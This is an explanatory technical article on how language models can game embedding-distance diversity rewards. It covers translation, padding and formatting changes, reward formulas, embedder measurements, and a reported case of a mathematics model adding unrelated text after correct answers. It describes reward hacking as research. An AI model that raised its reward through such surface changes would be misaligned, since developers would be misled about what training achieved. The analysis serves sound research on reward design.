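# How language models game embedding-distance rewards by changing the surface of a text and keeping its content

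## How a reward for embedding distance works and how it can be gamed

After post-training, a language model tends to give much the same answer each time it is asked the same question. This is harmless when the question has one right answer, but it is a defect when a user wants twenty story ideas or a list of rival hypotheses. Since at least 2024, researchers have tried to correct it by changing the training reward. One common method is the embedding-distance reward. A second, smaller model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an answer receives a higher reward the further its embedding is from those of other answers.

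The scheme rests on the assumption that a large distance between embeddings means a large difference in content. But changing the language or layout, or adding a paragraph of irrelevant text, can also increase the distance. A model may discover any of these changes during training and earn a higher reward while keeping the content the same.

### The parts of the reward

The *policy* is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y. Training on a reward shifts probability from low-scoring answers to high-scoring ones.

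An *embedder* is a model that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the text's *embedding*. Its makers train it to place texts of similar meaning close together. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedder often used in this literature, produces embeddings of 384 numbers. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) uses it to measure how much a model's lines of reasoning vary.

To compare two embeddings, researchers usually take the angle θ between them and ignore their lengths. The cosine of the angle is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The *cosine distance* turns this round, so that a larger number means a larger difference:

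d(a, b) = 1 − cos θ

Opposite vectors would have a distance of 2. *Creative Priming* (2026) caps the distance at 1, while some other papers halve it to keep it between 0 and 1, so a distance of 0.25 in one paper can equal 0.5 in another.

An embedding-distance reward measures how far an answer's embedding is from those of other answers. Some rewards compare the answer with its *response group*, the set of answers that the policy samples for one prompt in one training step, which is discarded after that step. Others measure the answer's novelty against an *archive*, a store of earlier answers that carries over from one step to the next.

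Researchers now routinely optimise such rewards with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, observe. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its response group. If answer i has reward r(i), its *advantage* is

A(i) = [r(i) − mean of the group's rewards] / [standard deviation of the group's rewards]

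Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A reward of 0.3 can therefore make an answer more likely on a hard prompt, where the other answers got 0.1, and less likely on an easy prompt, where the others got more.

The last part is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The training objective subtracts β times the divergence between the policy and a fixed *reference model*. The reference is usually the language model before this round of training, as *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The penalty is common but optional, and Gao and colleagues, for example, leave it out of their experiments.

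### Why developers reward distance

If two answers are equally good, a policy that only ever gives one of them gets as much reward as a policy that gives both, so an ordinary reward does not stop training from dropping the second answer. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) describe how this happens in models that write test prompts. Once training has found a few prompts that work, it reinforces those few and the model settles on them.

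*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) illustrates this loss, commonly called mode collapse, with the prompt "Name a shade of blue". The paper's trained model gave 40 distinct shades in 100 answers, 122% more than the model it started from, so the starting model gave about 18. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues found a more extreme case in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025). They trained a model on a quality reward alone and sampled 100 recommendations of a city to visit. The model recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times.

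The obvious remedy is a second reward term for being different. A version that takes little compute counts shared word sequences, but a model can earn it by paraphrasing. *ExTra* (2026) compared novelty by embedding with novelty by four-token sequences on reasoning tasks. The embedding version was only 1 percentage point better on single attempts but 5 points better on the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The paper's explanation is that rewarding word-level novelty can yield paraphrases of one solution, whereas embeddings pick out solutions that differ in meaning. So people adopted embeddings partly to avoid rewarding surface variation, but embeddings are sensitive to it too.

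Developers then have to join distance to quality. Many add the two:

reward = quality + w × distance

where w is the weight of the distance term. Others multiply them, as in one of the methods that *Creative Priming* uses for comparison. A third option is a *quality gate*, a rule that pays the distance reward only to answers that are correct or score above a quality threshold. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, adopted a gate after finding that a bonus on all answers made training unstable, since a model could earn it with "novel garbage". A gate of this kind blocks nonsense. It does not by itself block a correct answer in the wrong language, because the answer is still correct.

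### Four forms of the distance term

Let d(i, j) be the cosine distance between answers i and j, in a group of K answers. The simplest form pays each answer its average distance from the others:

mean distance of i = [sum of d(i, j) over all j ≠ i] / (K − 1)

Averaging this over the whole group gives the mean distance over all pairs (2,016 pairs for 64 answers), which researchers also use to measure diversity. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) also uses pairwise distances, but it rewards each answer for its marginal contribution, the amount it adds to the diversity of the set, and counts only answers that fulfil the task.

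A known flaw of mean distance is that two tight clusters far apart score well, even though the group contains only two kinds of answer. When Chen and colleagues used pairwise distance for their city recommendations, 85 of the 100 answers were either New Orleans or Asheville.

The second form looks only at the closest other answer:

nearest-neighbour reward of i = smallest d(i, j) over all j ≠ i

When the reward is based on the distance to the nearest other answer in the group, an answer with a near-copy gets almost no reward, even if both are far from the rest. *Forty Shades of Blue* sets the reward to half this distance and uses groups of six answers.

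In the third form the comparison is with an archive:

archive reward of i = [sum of d(i, a) over the k items a in the archive that lie closest to i] / k

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*, write it as a negative mean similarity, which differs from this formula only by a constant.

Comparing each new text with only its k nearest neighbours addresses a problem in the earlier design of Hong and colleagues, which compared each new text with everything the model had produced during training. As that history grows, one more text hardly changes the comparison, so a policy that has found a single outlier can repeat it and keep earning nearly the full reward. Under the k-nearest rule, the repeats soon become each other's neighbours, and their reward falls.

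The fourth form scores the group as a whole. Put the cosines of all pairs into a K × K table L, the similarity matrix, with ones on the diagonal. The score is

group score = ln det(L + I)

where det is the determinant and I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). The determinant of L alone equals the squared volume of the solid that the embeddings span. Near-duplicates flatten the solid, so a group of clusters has almost no volume even if the clusters are far apart.

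A flat solid has a determinant near zero, though, and the logarithm of that falls towards minus infinity, which destabilises training. Adding I prevents this. Chen and colleagues, who propose this form, show that the score then stays between 0 and K. The range is narrower for vectors of length one. With four answers, the score is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 if all are identical and 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.77 if all are perpendicular. They credit each answer with the group's score minus the score the group would have without it. With this reward, the model recommended eleven cities in 100 answers, but it recommended Budapest in 45 of them.

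### An invented example

Suppose a prompt asks for a shade of blue and the policy samples four answers. All four say "navy" in slightly different English wording, and every pair has a cosine of 0.9 (all cosines here are made up). Translating one answer into Korean lowers its cosine with the other three to 0.5, even though it still says "navy". Replacing "navy" with "teal" in the English answer instead lowers the cosine only to 0.85, because nearly every word stays the same.

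Four answers form six pairs, and changing one answer affects three of those pairs. The mean distance over pairs was 0.10. The translation raises it to (3 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.50) / 6 = 0.30, and the new colour raises it to (3 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.15) / 6 = 0.125. The other measures give the same ranking.

| Four answers (invented cosines) | Mean distance over pairs | Nearest-neighbour reward of the changed answer | ln det(L + I) |
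|---|---|---|---|
| "Navy" four times, in English | 0.10 | 0.10 (each answer) | 1.83 |
| One "navy" put into Korean | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.11 |
| One "navy" changed to "teal" | 0.125 | 0.15 | 1.88 |
| "Navy" in four languages, all cosines 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 (each answer) | 2.47 |
| Four colours in one English wording, all cosines 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 (each answer) | 1.93 |

The translation gains between five and eight times as much as the new colour, depending on the form. The last two rows are more worrying, because a group with one colour in four languages scores far higher on every measure than a group with four colours.

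An archive changes only how long a translation keeps earning a high reward. If the archive holds only English "navy" answers, the first Korean answer earns 0.50 and the first "teal" earns 0.15, as before. With k = 16, and with Korean answers as similar to each other as the English ones are, the reward for Korean falls to 0.10 once the archive holds 16 of them. But the first Japanese answer would then earn a high reward again. Under an average over an archive of 1,000 English answers and the same 16 Korean ones, the reward for Korean would still be 0.49. The four forms combine distances differently, but all take them from the same embedder, so none can correct for an embedder that places a translation further away than a new idea.

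GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group mean, so a high reward for the Korean answer can lower the advantage of the "teal" answer. Suppose both appear in a group with two plain English "navy" answers, and all four are of equal quality. Under the mean-distance form, the Korean answer gets a reward of 0.50, "teal" gets 0.267 and each "navy" gets 0.25. The group mean is 0.317, which gives the Korean answer an advantage of about +1.73 and "teal" about −0.47. Training on this group therefore makes the new colour less likely.

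When a group of four answers contains only one of the two changes, the changed answer gets an advantage of 1.73 whether its lead is large or tiny, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the lead. The Korean answer's larger distance therefore helps it when the group also contains other unusual answers or differences in quality. It also helps in versions of GRPO that skip the division, such as the one Gao and colleagues use.

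Only measurement can settle whether a real embedder behaves like the invented one.

### What counts as a surface change, and as gaming

A *surface change* alters a text's language, format, length, register or tokens (the word pieces from which a model builds its text) but keeps the content the task asks for. *Gaming* means raising the measured reward without raising what the reward was meant to measure. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) uses the more common name, reward hacking, for when an agent exploits flaws or ambiguities in a reward function to score highly without solving the intended task. Neither term implies that the model has a plan, because trial and error against a reward formula is enough to produce this behavior.

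Both definitions depend on the task. Answering in Korean is a surface change if the prompt is "name a shade of blue", but it may be what the user wants if the prompt is "greet our guests in as many ways as you can". A sonnet and a limerick on the same theme are different answers to a request for a poem, but a proof rewritten as bullet points is still the same proof. Some answers change both content and surface. For example, answering "teal" in Korean can change both the colour and the language, and the embedding distance doesn't show how much of the reward came from each.

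Whether a policy is gaming the reward also depends on the reward's purpose. If a developer wants variety of language for its own sake, a policy that switches languages is doing what the developer intended. Diagnosing gaming therefore takes more than a rise in distance. It also requires a statement of what kind of variety the reward was meant to encourage, and papers that propose these rewards often describe the goal only as "semantic diversity".

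### When training finds the surface change

A higher reward for the Korean answer does not guarantee that training will teach the model to answer in Korean. The reference model may hardly ever answer an English prompt in Korean, and the KL penalty discourages moving away from the reference model. An exact formula describes the balance between the reward and the penalty.

Fix one prompt. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation: set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one. The result is ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + R(y)/β + a constant, or

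π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

The best policy gives each answer its probability under the reference model multiplied by an exponential of its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form back through control theory and identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics.

Now compare the changed answer with the unchanged one. Let their quality be equal and hold the other answers fixed. Quality cancels, and what remains is the difference in distance, the gain g. Relative to the reference model, the odds of the changed answer grow by the factor

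exp(w × g / β)

In the example, the Korean answer has a mean distance of 0.50 and an unchanged answer has 0.10, so g = 0.4. Suppose the reference model gives the Korean answer with probability 0.0001 and β = 0.1. With a weight of 1, the factor is e⁴ ≈ 55 and the probability rises to about 0.5%, so a developer reading through samples could easily miss the Korean answer. Its probability reaches 50% at a weight of about 2.3. With a weight of 5, the factor is e²⁰, nearly 500 million, and the Korean answer is nearly certain. "Teal", with a gain of 0.05 and the same starting probability, reaches only 0.12% at a weight of 5.

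The exponential makes the weight risky to tune. Doubling the weight or halving β squares the factor, so a developer who raises the weight in modest steps may see nothing odd for several steps and then a sudden switch. *ExTra* reports that its method did best with a novelty weight of 1 and lost a good deal of performance at 5. Its scale differs from that of the invented example, and performance can drop for reasons other than surface changes, but the result shows how soon a distance term can start to dominate as its weight rises.

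The calculation leaves out several things, most importantly that the other answers do not stay fixed. As Korean answers become more common, each one is compared with more Korean answers in its group, so its advantage shrinks. If two Korean answers have a cosine of 0.9, as two English ones do, the advantage at a Korean share p is 0.4 × (1 − 2p), which falls to zero when half the answers are Korean. With the weight still at 5, the Korean share stops changing at about 29%, rather than near 100%. That outcome is milder but still hardly good, and an answer in a third language would then be further from the average answer than either an English or a Korean one, so the reward would still favour new languages.

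A second correction concerns GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. An answer that lies far from the others in its group also raises their distances, and so raises the mean that is subtracted from its own reward. Gao and colleagues prove that, for a bonus that is added to quality and depends symmetrically on pairs of answers, the expected update keeps only (K − 2) / (2(K − 1)) of the bonus's weight in the group's total reward, where K is the number of answers in the group. This fraction is zero at K = 2, 1/3 at K = 4 and 3/7 at K = 8.

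The odds calculation above counts only an answer's own distance. Measured against that, the share GRPO keeps is twice as large, (K − 2) / (K − 1) of the weight relative to quality: still nothing at K = 2, but two thirds in a group of four. A nominal weight of 5 then acts like 3.3. This weakens the reward for Korean and for "teal" alike and leaves their order as it was. Gao and colleagues note that, for such symmetric bonuses and K above 2, a developer can recover the intended strength by raising the weight, threefold at K = 4. The same step would restore the full pull of surface changes. (The division by the standard deviation also rescales rewards against β, so the percentages above are best read as orders of magnitude.)

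The formula describes an end point that training has to reach by sampling. Punjwani and Goldblum write that reinforcement learning of this kind "can only reinforce what the model samples". Their standard run has 300 steps with 4 prompts each and 16 answers per prompt, which makes 19,200 answers. If the probabilities stayed at their starting values, a change that the reference model makes once in 10,000 answers would appear about twice in such a run. A change that it makes once in a million would most likely never appear, however high its reward. A change that it makes once in 100 would appear about 190 times, and each appearance can earn an advantage of almost 4 in a group of 16 otherwise similar answers.

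So training should first find the changes that the reference model already makes now and then. Surface changes are more likely to be among these because they are easy to make. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues in general terms that optimisation shifts probability towards superficial features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* argues that, on hard problems, the reward for a correct answer is rare, while the reward for a different one is much easier to get. To earn the reward for difference with a new proof, the model has to find one, but it can also earn the reward by accident, when one response in a group of similar ones slips into another language or adds a few stray sentences after the answer.

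## What one common embedder responds to besides content

Two of the training runs in later sections, one on mathematics and one on open-ended questions, used a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to measure distances. It was released in August 2021 and is downloaded well over 200 million times a month from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, according to *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, a reference page by the software vendor Superlinked. Its design is simple enough to predict which surface changes should move an embedding, and very roughly by how much. Researchers have measured some of these effects, mostly on related models and newer embedders.

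### From text to vector

The embedder first lowercases the text and splits it into *word pieces* from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. A common word is one piece, while "embeddings" becomes "em", "bed", "ding" and "s". Spaces and line breaks help mark where words end but do not become pieces themselves.

Each piece then gets a vector of 384 numbers. Six layers of processing adjust every vector in the light of the others, so "navy" beside "ships" ends up with a different vector from "navy" beside "blue". According to the specifications on Hugging Face, the embedder then averages these vectors and scales the result to length one. With n pieces and final vectors h₁ to hₙ, that is

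m = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n

embedding = m / (length of m)

Averaging vectors discards information, because different sets of vectors can have the same mean. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) measures how often this happens with pairs of Wikipedia texts. It finds that trained embedders tend to merge different texts less than the language models they started from, though the one improvement it reports for a Nomic embedder is small (from 0.139 to 0.122 on the paper's scale, where lower is better).

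Nothing so far makes texts of similar meaning land close together. That comes from *contrastive training*. As DeepInfra, a company that hosts the model, explains, the embedder receives one sentence of a pair and has to pick out its partner from a set of randomly drawn sentences. Its makers used about a billion pairs. In the usual form of the method, the loss for pair i in a batch of pairs (a, b) is

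loss(i) = −ln [ exp(s × cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)) / sum over all j of exp(s × cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)) ]

where cos is the cosine of two embeddings and s is a fixed scale. The loss falls as the partner's cosine rises above those of the other candidates.

This loss depends only on how much closer the partner is than the other sentences. It doesn't make a distance of 0.4 mean twice as much difference in content as 0.2, although a distance reward is twice as large at 0.4. Randomly drawn sentences are also usually about other subjects, so recognising the subject is usually enough to find the partner. The answers in a response group all respond to the same prompt, and the embedder has had less training in telling such texts apart.

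The training data give some idea of which surface changes the embedder should ignore. Its Hugging Face page, *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, lists collections that pair a question with a reworded duplicate, a Wikipedia sentence with a simpler version, and a long sentence with a compressed one. Training on such pairs moves the embeddings of texts that differ in wording and, to some extent, in register and length closer together. No collection on the list pairs a sentence with its translation, and the page gives English as the model's only language.

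### What this means for a distance reward

The embedder breaks text in another script into single characters or maps it to a catch-all "unknown" piece, and it has had little training on what those pieces mean. The Korean word for "navy" should therefore land far from the English word. Two Korean answers with different content may also land close together, since they share many uninformative pieces. If so, a policy that had switched to Korean would earn little reward for new ideas in Korean.

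By default, the embedder drops everything after the first 256 word pieces, which is roughly 190 English words, or fewer if the text contains mathematical notation. Its model card, Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, recommends it for sentences and short paragraphs. If two answers share their first 256 pieces, the distance between them is zero, even if one goes on to a correct result and the other to a wrong one. An irrelevant opening of 100 pieces leaves room for only 156 pieces of the answer, and an opening of 256 pieces leaves out the answer entirely. Irrelevant text at the end affects the distance only if the answer is shorter than 256 pieces.

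Within the limit, every piece has the same weight in the average, so added text counts in proportion to its length. Suppose the pieces of an answer average to a vector u, and those of the added text average to a vector v of the same length as u and perpendicular to it. If the added text is r times as long as the answer, the combined average points in the direction of u + r × v, and

cosine with the original answer = 1 / √(1 + r²)

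If two copies of the same answer have different additions that are also perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the copies is 1 / (1 + r²).

| Length of added text relative to the answer | Distance from the original answer | Distance between two copies with different additions |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Half | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Equal | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Double | 0.55 | 0.80 |

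Two identical answers can thus reach a distance of 0.5 if each is followed by unrelated text as long as the answer. Short answers are the most vulnerable, because adding one sentence to a one-word answer makes r about 10. Real distances are probably smaller, because the calculation leaves out what any two English texts have in common. It also leaves out how the answer and the added text affect each other's vectors through the six layers.

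### What the measurements can establish

In all the studies below, researchers give an embedder fixed texts and compare the vectors. A large distance between a text and its translation shows that a policy could game the reward by translating, but only a training run can show whether a policy does this.

The evidence is also uneven. Researchers have measured the effect of a text's language in several ways and the effect of paraphrase on a broad range of data. There is a large benchmark for style, but most of it concerns authorship. Only one test measures padding directly, and its scores are hard to convert into distances. None of the studies tests lists, headings or markdown (the symbols that mark up headings and bold type in plain text). The embedders in these studies most closely related to all-MiniLM-L6-v2 are all-mpnet-base-v2, a larger embedder from the same project, and all-MiniLM-L12-v2,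 a version with twelve layers.

### Language

People who build multilingual search engines have known about this problem for years. *LAReQA* (2020) calls it *same-language bias*: embeddings cluster by language, and a wrong answer in the language of the question can outrank a right answer in another. *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation* (2020) tested whether embedders rank sentence pairs by similarity less accurately when pairs from several languages are pooled than when each language is ranked separately. Accuracy dropped for LASER and LaBSE, two multilingual embedders. It hardly dropped for mUSE or for models trained by the paper's own method, which teaches a model to give a translation the same vector as the original. The bias therefore depends on how an embedder is trained.

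The most useful comparison for a distance reward is between a translation and a text with different content. *Steering beyond Language* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) compared each of 1,500 sentences in 18 languages with its translation and with an unrelated sentence in its own language. The unrelated sentence was closer to the original in 36.2% of comparisons. On average, the distance to the translation was 85.6% of the distance to the unrelated sentence.

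An answer that only replaces one colour or city with another should be much closer to the original than an unrelated sentence is. With an embedder like this one, translating an answer would therefore probably earn far more reward than giving a new idea, as in the invented example of the four blues. But the embeddings came from LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model that wasn't trained as an embedder, so the result may overstate the problem for models that were.

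Much of the language signal seems to lie in a few directions. Lin and colleagues estimated the 14 directions in which translations of the same sentence differ most and removed them from the language model's internal vectors. This raised one embedding method's score on Tatoeba, a test of matching sentences with their translations, from 12.95 to 47.85.

Dedicated embedders also favor text in the question's language. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, tested multilingual-e5-large on a pool of 488 passages, each in ten languages. For each of 900 Chinese questions, they took the 20 closest passages and removed every version of the correct one. The remaining passages did not answer the question. On average, 17.0 of them were in Chinese and 0.4 were in the other nine languages combined, even though Chinese made up only a tenth of the pool.

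The bias varies widely with the language of the question. For English questions, 72% of the ten versions of the correct passage reached the top 20, compared with 26% for Chinese questions and 18% for Russian ones. A policy that answers English prompts may therefore gain less from switching language under this embedder than the Chinese result suggests. Embedders also differ. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) finds that multilingual-E5 is biased toward the query's language almost as strongly as BM25, a search formula that only matches words, while an embedder from Nomic retrieves much more evenly across languages.

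*Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023) used a multilingual version of the embedder Sentence-BERT to compare sets of image captions in one language with sets in several, using a measure similar to a mean-distance reward. The mean cosine distance rose from 0.521 in single-language sets to 0.753 in mixed sets for captions by the model LLaVA, and from 0.321 to 0.612 for the captioning system Vertex. Some of the increase may be real variety in content, since the paper's main argument is that captions in different languages mention different things.

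These figures don't cover all-MiniLM-L6-v2. But most of these embedders had multilingual training and still had some bias, so there is little reason to expect an English-only embedder to have less.

### Formatting

Formatting can affect an embedding only if it survives tokenization, the step that splits text into pieces. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) put spaces before and after single words and checked how well the resulting similarities matched human judgments. The spaces changed the scores of the OpenAI, Voyage and Qwen embedders, but not those of all-mpnet-base-v2, BGE-large-en-v1.5 and embed-english-v3.0. Extra spaces, line breaks and capital letters should have no effect on all-MiniLM-L6-v2, because they disappear before the embedder computes any vectors.

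Heavier damage to the text does affect its embedding. In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) tested five commercial embedders on biomedical papers, news articles and US bills. They made readable but damaged copies by capitalising characters at random, deleting every tenth character or replacing letters with digits ("3" for "e"). They also scrambled the order of words or sentences, and used a summary of each document for comparison. In their view, a robust embedder should place the damaged copy closest to the original, then the summary, then the scrambled text. On this test, the best of the five, gemini-embedding-001, scored 0.319 out of 1, and text-embedding-3-small scored 0.011.

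These scores make the embedder look worse than it is. A scrambled document still contains all its words or sentences, so an embedder can reasonably place it close to the original and fail the test without reacting much to typographical damage. The scoring rule is also unclear, because in the main text a document passes only if all three comparisons come out right, while the appendix averages the three pass rates.

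If the appendix is right, no embedder gets above about a third because the two comparisons that involve scrambled text nearly always fail. The remaining comparison is between the damaged copy and the summary. text-embedding-3-small would then pass that comparison for only about 3% of documents, so at least one kind of damage would nearly always move a text's embedding further than summarising the text does. This interpretation of the scores is a guess, but the effect would be large for a change that leaves the text readable.

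A language model is more likely to produce bullet points than random capitals. Under the averaging calculation above, ten bullet marks in an answer of 250 pieces should change its embedding by less than 0.001. Turning prose into a list usually changes the sentences too, and that may matter more than the marks. Digits in place of letters should have a larger effect, because they break familiar words into unfamiliar pieces. (Rare and anomalous tokens come up again with the red-team models.)

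### Length and padding

Making every answer longer does not by itself spread the embeddings out. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) describes earlier findings of *length-induced embedding collapse*, in which longer texts have embeddings that vary less and are harder to tell apart. The paper argues that length is not the main cause. Across three embedders and two collections of text, it finds that severe crowding occurs alongside shifts of meaning within a text. A text that moves between many subjects has an embedding close to their average, so the embeddings of such texts tend to be close together.

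If this carries over to answers in a response group, it limits the ways padding can raise the reward. A policy that adds a bit of everything to every answer would move their embeddings closer together. The table above assumes instead that each answer is padded with a different subject. One padded answer among several plain ones should also score well, since the plain answers' embeddings don't change.

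The direct test of padding is again by Goel and colleagues. They inserted lorem ipsum, the meaningless Latin-like text that designers use as filler, at the beginning, middle or end of a document. The filler was 15%, 50% or 100% as long as the document. They expected the similarity to the original to fall to

1 / (1 + p)

where p is the length of the filler relative to the document, so to 0.87, 0.67 and 0.50. An embedder's score is one minus its average error against these values. Across six collections of documents, the five embedders scored between about 0.70 and 0.81.

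Even an embedder that ignored the filler entirely, with a similarity of 1 throughout, would score 0.68, so the results are compatible with embedders that barely respond to filler. They are also compatible with some that respond too strongly, because the score treats errors in both directions alike and the paper gives no raw similarities. Lorem ipsum is also unusual padding because it has no subject, and an embedder might respond differently to a fluent paragraph about gardening.

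All-MiniLM-L6-v2 would behave differently on documents of this size because it embeds only the first 256 word pieces of a text. Many of the documents run to more than 1,000 words, so filler at the end would have no effect, while 256 or more pieces of filler at the beginning would replace all of the document's text in the model's input.

### Register and authorial style

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on tasks where style matters more than subject. Of its 96 datasets, 58 concern the styles of individual authors, and others cover register, dialect, genre or period. On the overall English score, the best specialised style embedder reached 50.8. Two embedders built for meaning, all-mpnet-base-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, reached 40.3 and 34.7. A simple count of function words, such as "the" and "instead of", scored 36.5.

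The separate tasks show that both embeddings contain information about style, but in the Qwen embedder it hardly affects the cosine, which is all that a distance reward uses. In one type of task, the cosine has to separate pairs of texts with the same label, such as the same author, from pairs with different labels. Chance is 50. All-mpnet-base-v2 scored 60.4 and 63.9 on the two versions of this task, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 51.6 and 52.8. In another task, a simple classifier has to recover linguistic features of a text from its embedding. Each feature has five equally common levels, so chance is 20%. All-mpnet-base-v2 scored 45.6% and Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 43.0%.

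These tasks mostly depend on subtle differences between writers. A policy can make much cruder changes, such as turning an explanation into a sea shanty. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) examines changes closer to that kind. It starts from 96 texts by Stéphane Tufféry that tell the story of one Paris bus journey in different styles. Three language models each rewrote every text in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, producing 864 imitations. The paper uses 13 embedders to compare these imitations with Tufféry's texts and with 288 passages by the three authors. It concludes that embeddings reliably capture authorial style and that the signal persists after rewriting.

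The evidence for a single embedder is weaker. The paper's main measure combines all 13 embedders into one two-dimensional map. The paper also reports purity for each embedder, which measures how well an automatic grouping recovers the three sets of texts. All-MiniLM-L12-v2 has the lowest value, 0.572, and xlm-roberta-large the highest, 0.765. But the three sets differ in subject as well as in style. Most of the values are also lower than the usual definition of purity allows. With sets of 96, 288 and 864 texts, purity cannot be lower than 0.69, the share of the largest set, so these values must come from a variant of the measure or from a subset of the texts.

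The low value for all-MiniLM-L12-v2 could reflect a weak response to style, but it could equally come from giving French prose to an embedder trained on English. Together with the benchmark results, this suggests that changing a text's style moves its embedding, though probably less than changing its language does, and that the size of the effect varies a good deal between embedders.

### Paraphrase

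One reason for using embeddings in the reward was their resistance to paraphrase, which is fairly good. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) used a language model, gemma3-27b, to rewrite the texts of standard embedding tests and then ran the tests again. Word edits averaged 81% of a text's length. Four language models rated how well the rewritten texts kept their meaning, and their average ratings were between 4.2 and 4.7 out of 5. Human raters, who checked eight languages other than English, gave an average of 4.05.

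The main English test measures how closely an embedder's ranking of text pairs by similarity matches human ratings. A score of 100 would be perfect agreement.

| Embedder | Original texts | Paraphrased texts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 80.4 | 75.4 | −5.0 |
| embeddinggemma-300m | 69.3 | 67.6 | −1.7 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 84.4 | 79.3 | −5.1 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 81.5 | 78.8 | −2.7 |
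| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 84.9 | 79.9 | −5.0 |

The embedders keep most of their accuracy after a rewrite that changes most of the words. Some of the loss may come from the paraphrases, which did not preserve the meaning perfectly. Using a larger embedder did not help, since the Qwen3 version with 0.6 billion parameters lost 4.2 points, slightly less than the one with 8 billion. These losses measure changes in ranking, not how far a paraphrase moves a single embedding. Under GRPO's rescaling, even a small movement could still be rewarded if nothing else in the group varied.

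The effect also seems to depend on length. On the only English dataset of long texts, which average 461 words, scores rose by half a point on average, while on one set of short sentences they fell by more than ten points. Frank and Afli suggest that each word carries more weight in a short text, so a synonym can shift the embedding further. If they are right, a policy can gain more from rewording one-line answers than from rewording essays.

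## Mathematics answers followed by unrelated text

In September 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that a model trained to give correct and varied solutions to school mathematics problems had learned to solve the problem and then write about something else. This padding did not affect the correctness check, but it moved the whole answer's embedding away from those of the other answers.

### What the reward pays for

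Their method, DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization), adds the determinant form of the distance reward to a quality reward. For each prompt the policy samples k answers, and training tries to maximise the expected value of

r(1) + … + r(k) + α × ln det(L) − β × KL divergence

where r(i) is the quality of answer i, L is the group's similarity matrix and α is the weight of the diversity term.

The objective has a geometric interpretation. Suppose α equals β, and draw each answer y as an arrow in the direction of its embedding, with a squared length of

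π_ref(y) × exp(r / α)

The best policy then samples each group of answers with a probability proportional to the squared volume that the arrows span. This follows from a property of determinants, which is that making one arrow a times as long multiplies the squared volume by a². Good groups therefore have long arrows (high quality) that point in different directions (different embeddings).

If the quality reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, every response with a right final answer gets the same factor exp(1/α), whatever else it contains. Text after the final answer can therefore change the direction of the response's embedding without losing that factor. The extra text lowers π_ref(y), but this reduction is smallest when the reference model was likely to write that text.

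For actual training, Chen and colleagues add the identity matrix to L, as described earlier, and give each answer its own leave-one-out credit:

credit of i = r(i) + α × ln [ det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ]

where L₋ᵢ is the similarity matrix without answer i. They prove that the logarithm lies between 0 and ln(1 + k). For embeddings of length one the range is narrower. It runs from ln((k + 1)/k), when all k answers are identical, to ln 2, when answer i is perpendicular to all the others. In a group of four, that is 0.22 to 0.69.

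With α = 1, an answer can gain at most 0.47 by being different, and it loses 1 by being wrong. A policy therefore gets the most reward by putting correctness first and increasing distance only among correct answers.

### The coins and the dog

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The prompt asked for the final answer after four hash signs, and in the runs that went wrong, the quality reward depended only on that answer.

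In one problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than she has silver coins, and the task is to find the total. The trained model calculates that she has 40 silver coins and 110 coins altogether, and writes 110 after the marker. It then writes a competition-style multiple-choice mathematics question about the units digit of the sum of the powers of 5 up to 5²⁰⁰⁵, and begins to solve it.

The answer passes the correctness check because 110 is right. The previous section's rough model of padding shows why it also earns more for diversity. If one of four copies of a solution has unrelated text of equal length added to it, that copy gets a diversity credit of 0.49 and each plain copy gets 0.26. If all four are correct, GRPO's comparison depends only on this difference. Such groups should be common late in training, since the paper's trained models solve about 77% of the test problems at the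 first attempt.

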